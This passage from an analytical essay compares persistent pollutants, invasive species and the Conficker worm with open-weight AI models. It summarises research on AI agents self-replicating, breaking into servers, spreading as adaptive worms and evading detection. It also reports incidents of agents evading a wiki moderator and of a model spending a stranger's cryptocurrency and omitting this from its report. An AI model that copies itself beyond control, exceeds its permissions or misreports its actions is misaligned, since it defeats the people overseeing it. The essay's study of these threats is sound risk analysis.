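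A mandatory review might also be challenged in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech regardless. The United States may already have something close to a licensing system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, describes the August framework as a de facto licensing system, although it is officially voluntary.

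US restrictions on Chinese models have so far been piecemeal. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. It describes bans on government purchases and technical defences against distillation instead. An article in Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models, and China's progress would probably not slow.

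An American law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but export controls can make the next model harder to train. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that limits announced by the Commerce Department on 16 November restrict AI chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo and require licences for five more countries. Such controls resemble closing a PCB factory more than collecting the electrical transformers that already contain PCBs. They may delay future models, but they do nothing about Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3, which people can already download.

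## Agency: what changes if a model can act to keep itself running

A copy of Llama 2 on a disk does nothing to preserve itself, and neither does a molecule of PFOA. But developers also run models as agents, which are programs that choose their own steps towards a goal somebody has set. An agent could in principle copy its weights to another computer and keep running after its developer tried to stop it. People who say that AI is out of control might therefore mean either that nobody can recall every copy of a model or that a model is acting to keep itself running.

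### Four things "out of control" can mean

Something may be out of control because it lasts, spreads, cannot be recalled, or resists recall. These conditions often occur together, but they don't have to.

Persistence, spread, being impossible to recall and resisting recall are separate properties. A model file in a locked safe can last for decades without spreading. A cold spreads through a city every winter, although each patient recovers in a week or two. The refrigerant HFO-1234yf cannot be recalled once it leaks, even though it breaks down within days. An escaped zoo animal resists recall by hiding from its keepers, but they usually catch it.

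AI agents have already resisted removal, though they could still be recalled. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded its moderator's attempts to stop them. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time by switching off the models.

Of the four conditions, only resisting recall seems to require agency, and evolution can produce something similar without it.

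### From drifting chemicals to planning agents

PCBs only drift. Wind, water and food chains carry them, and once factories stop making them, the total can only fall.

An invasive species can also increase its own numbers. In 1935 Australian researchers imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released the young to eat beetles in the sugar cane. The toads have since spread across northern Australia. In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that the toads were advancing about five times as fast as in the early decades, and that the first to reach a new area had longer legs than those that followed. The fastest toads arrive first and breed with each other, so their descendants tend to be faster still, without any planning by the toads.

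Animals that reproduce in the wild can sometimes still be removed. Coypu, large South American rodents, escaped from British fur farms in the 1930s and burrowed into riverbanks. Government trappers eliminated them between 1981 and 1989. The trappers would earn a large bonus for finishing, so they had no reason to leave a few animals alive to keep their jobs.

Conficker, a computer worm, or program that copies itself from one machine to another, appeared in November 2008. Its first version spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed, so it reached only machines whose owners had not installed the update. The next version also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, so it could infect updated machines too. Infected machines checked for instructions at web addresses that the worm generated each day. Security companies and internet authorities tried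 to register or block those addresses before the worm's makers could use them. The makers then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes nearly a year of such efforts to contain the worm.

The defenders cut the makers off from the infected machines, and the makers gave up on the worm. But Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million machines still had it six years later. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, and the study found no evidence that these made a difference.

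Conficker adapted only while its makers were rewriting it. After that, it followed fixed rules with nobody directing it, and still survived six years of clean-up. An AI agent might be able to adapt on its own, by noticing that a defence had worked and trying something else.

| Case | How it spreads | How it changes when people try to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs in the environment | Wind, water and animals carry them | It doesn't |
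| Cane toads | They breed and travel | Any adaptation takes generations |
| Conficker | It copies itself by fixed rules | Only when programmers write a new version |
| An AI agent that holds its own weights | It could copy itself to machines it chose | It could revise its plan within minutes |

### The argument from the chemicals

The history of the chemicals supports a short argument:

1. PCBs, DDT and PFAS have no agency.
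2. PCBs, DDT and PFAS have passed beyond recall.
3. Therefore, something can pass beyond recall without having agency.

One example would be enough to prove that something can become impossible to recall without agency. The argument is useful against the reassuring idea that people can always recall a model that has no goals of its own. It does not show that any particular model will become impossible to recall, or that this would happen for the same reasons as with chemicals.

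### Did the chemicals escape control, or did people?

Someone could object that human agency already played a large part in the history of these chemicals, because people evaded control even though the molecules did not. Owners kept their PCB transformers, 3M and DuPont went on selling PFAS after their own tests had shown harm, and governments were slow to stop them.

If everyone involved began to cooperate tomorrow, owners would hand over the remaining PCB equipment and incinerators could destroy it over some years, so the objection is right about the stocks. But the PCBs in the ocean, the DDT in Antarctic ice and the PFAS in rain would stay where they are, because even willing people could not collect them at a bearable cost. Human choices explain how these chemicals got out, but not why nobody can get them back.

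The objection is much stronger for open weights than for chemicals. If everyone who had a copy of a model cooperated, they could delete nearly all the copies in an afternoon. A few would survive on forgotten disks, where they would do nothing unless somebody found and ran them. A published model cannot be recalled mainly because some people want to keep it and nobody can find or compel them all.

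It still offers little reassurance, because a developer has hardly more control over thousands of strangers than over the wind, and the model can't be recalled even though it has no agency of its own. The strangers don't have to be defiant, either. Few victims of the Conficker worm can have wanted to keep it, and most probably didn't know they had it. The Register (2015) reports that about 284,000 of the infected machines also carried another malicious program, GameOver Zeus, which suggests that nobody was looking after them.

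The objection does affect what governments should do. People respond to laws and payments, as the coypu trappers did, so a government may be able to reduce the number of copies even if it cannot reach zero. Keeping computers well maintained may matter more than campaigns to remove copies. Asghari and colleagues found that differences between countries, such as how many people used unlicensed software, explained much of the variation in Conficker infections.

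### Why agency would still matter

Agency still matters, even though the chemicals persisted without it. A passive pollutant does not adapt to clean-up. Carbon filtering that removes PFOA from a town's water this year will work just as well in twenty years, so engineers can improve the method slowly and rely on what they have learned. Malaria programmes could not rely on DDT in the same way, because mosquitoes evolved resistance to it.

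An agent might adapt much faster than mosquitoes did to DDT. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that ordinary computer worms exploit a fixed list of flaws, so repairing those flaws stops them. A worm that uses a language model can look for another way in when the first one fails.

The difference can be large, as a formula that epidemiologists use for vaccines shows. Suppose that each infected machine would infect R others before somebody cleaned it, if none of them had been repaired. Now suppose that a share p of machines gets a repair, and that the repair cuts a machine's chance of infection by a fraction e. Each infected machine then infects R(1 − ep) others. The outbreak shrinks if this number is less than 1, which means that

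ep > 1 − 1/R.

If R is 4, ep has to be more than 0.75:

| How much a repair cuts the chance of infection | Share of machines that need the repair |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 75% |
| 90% | More than 83% |
| 80% | More than 94% |
| 70% | Repairing every machine is not enough |

If a worm follows fixed rules, a good repair keeps defenders near the top row of the table. An agent that kept finding new ways into repaired machines would move them down it. In the bottom row they could still win, but only if they also lowered R, for example by disconnecting networks from each other or finding infected machines sooner.

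Copies of a model would probably not adapt the way toads do. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent that copies its weights file makes a perfect copy, so its descendants have no variation for natural selection to act on. But copies can pass on what they have learned without changing their weights. In Anthropic experiments that Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, small models left notes for later copies. The success rate for one stage of copying, setting up a working model on a new machine, rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

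Some agents could spread without copying any weights. The essay *Personality self-replicators* considers agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and some free software and call a language model to do their thinking. To reproduce, such an agent needs to copy only the text files. These files are easy to alter, so the agents could evolve by natural selection. If they depend on a hosted model, its developer can refuse to serve them, but they would be much harder to stop if they could switch to a good enough open-weight model.

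### What the tests show

The British AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) was the first broad set of tests for this ability. It covers four things an agent would need to do: obtain its weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without coming back under human control. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were counted.

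Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Outside a laboratory, the failures might also alert somebody. The models were good at buying computing power but poor at setting up copies that would last, and every model failed a simulated bank-style identity check. UK AISI concluded that the models "do not currently pose a credible threat of self-replication".

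Scores have been rising quickly, though. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The institute still thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

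RepliBench tests the steps separately, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could put them together. Earlier tests of the whole copying process were rather easy. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* replies that the study had statistical gaps and a fairly trivial copying task.

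Researchers set harder tests in 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the research group Palisade, reports that three of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models broke into a vulnerable server and installed themselves there, and that the copies then did the same to new targets. The smallest, with 27 billion weights, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts while running on a single chip. Among hosted models, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, up from 6 percent for Opus 4, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent, up from 0 for GPT-5.

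Only some of these percentages measure self-replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself, including its weights, without human supervision. By that definition, only the Qwen models replicated, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed a copy of a Qwen model rather than of themselves. The high score for Opus 4.6 shows that it is good at breaking into a weak server and installing software, which would be more useful to an attacker than to a model trying to escape from its developer.

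A month later Guan and colleagues described a worm that ran on an open-weight model. They released it 15 times, for a week each, in an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices with common security weaknesses. On average it gained control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20, over as many as seven generations. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Because the worm ran on captured machines, no AI company could have cut it off.

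The worm's target was easy in some respects because the researchers had planted the weaknesses. The worm also made no attempt to hide, so the experiment does not show how it would fare against people looking for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence that such worms can adapt than that they can operate secretly. According to the same paper, ordinary measures such as separating networks, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing flaws still interrupt the worm's spread.

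In October, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. In their tests, models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the whole process, reaching all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

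GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It was spreading a model with only 8 billion weights, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Nolan also quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, who objects that the researchers told the models to spread and let them into the target machines without a login.

These are fair criticisms of the claim that self-replicating models are nearly here. They count less against the trend, because the tests in May and June did require models to break in. Together, the tests show that models can now carry out the whole process of self-replication on weak, unguarded machines. Nobody has shown that a model can do this against an alert defender, or keep itself running for months.

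### Hardware, money and detection

The most capable models are too big to move easily. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion weights, so they have to run in data centers, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who point out that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would look suspicious.

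That objection is weaker for small models. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes, or 14 when compressed, which is no more than many video games. An agent running on a small model would be easier to hide but less able to get around obstacles. How much protection that limitation gives depends on how good small models become.

Cheap devices also run AI poorly. Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes more than 20 minutes. The researchers estimate, according to 华尔街见闻, that two million hijacked devices, about as many as one real criminal network had at its peak, would supply only as much computing power as 40 advanced AI chips. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a replicator might be slow, taking days to double its number of copies.

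Even slow growth can outpace occasional clean-ups. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold in a month, so a monthly clean-up that removed 99 percent of them would still leave about ten times as many as the previous one did. In practice, growth would slow as the replicator ran out of vulnerable devices.

An agent that rented its computers would need an income. If a suitable chip costs $2 an hour, one copy needs about $1,400 a month, and identity checks may keep it from opening an account. It could steal instead. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes an OpenAI model that ran out of funds for a coding task, spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet without being told to, and did not mention this in its report. It was only test currency, and the model was trying to finish its task, not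 to pay for copies of itself.

A model that steals computing power avoids paying for it, but the owners may notice. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being discovered each week. With one copy, defenders would probably take more than a year to find it. With 100 copies, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in the first week, but removing it would leave 99 others. Spreading therefore makes a replicator easier to discover but harder to eliminate, because "every copy must be disabled", in the words of the Palisade paper.

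The same is true of a file that people have downloaded. But an agent has to run to act, and running uses electricity and processor time that somebody may notice. Yet an agent that defenders miss could start spreading again without anyone's help.

### Who would set the goal

In the tests by Palisade, Guan and colleagues, and Anthropic, people gave the models the goal of spreading. As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to. In the incidents on the German wiki and with the stranger's wallet, agents went beyond what people wanted, but neither incident shows an agent pursuing survival for its own sake.

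A model could resist recall without any desire to survive. A criminal could tell it to keep spreading, just as Conficker's makers programmed their worm to. An ordinary goal might also be enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a scenario in which agents run a service while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. An agent could copy itself just to keep the service available.

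Anthropic advises making devices harder to break into and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Defenders can also use adaptable tools. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own system to find and repair vulnerable machines, which would help most with neglected computers like those where Conficker persisted.
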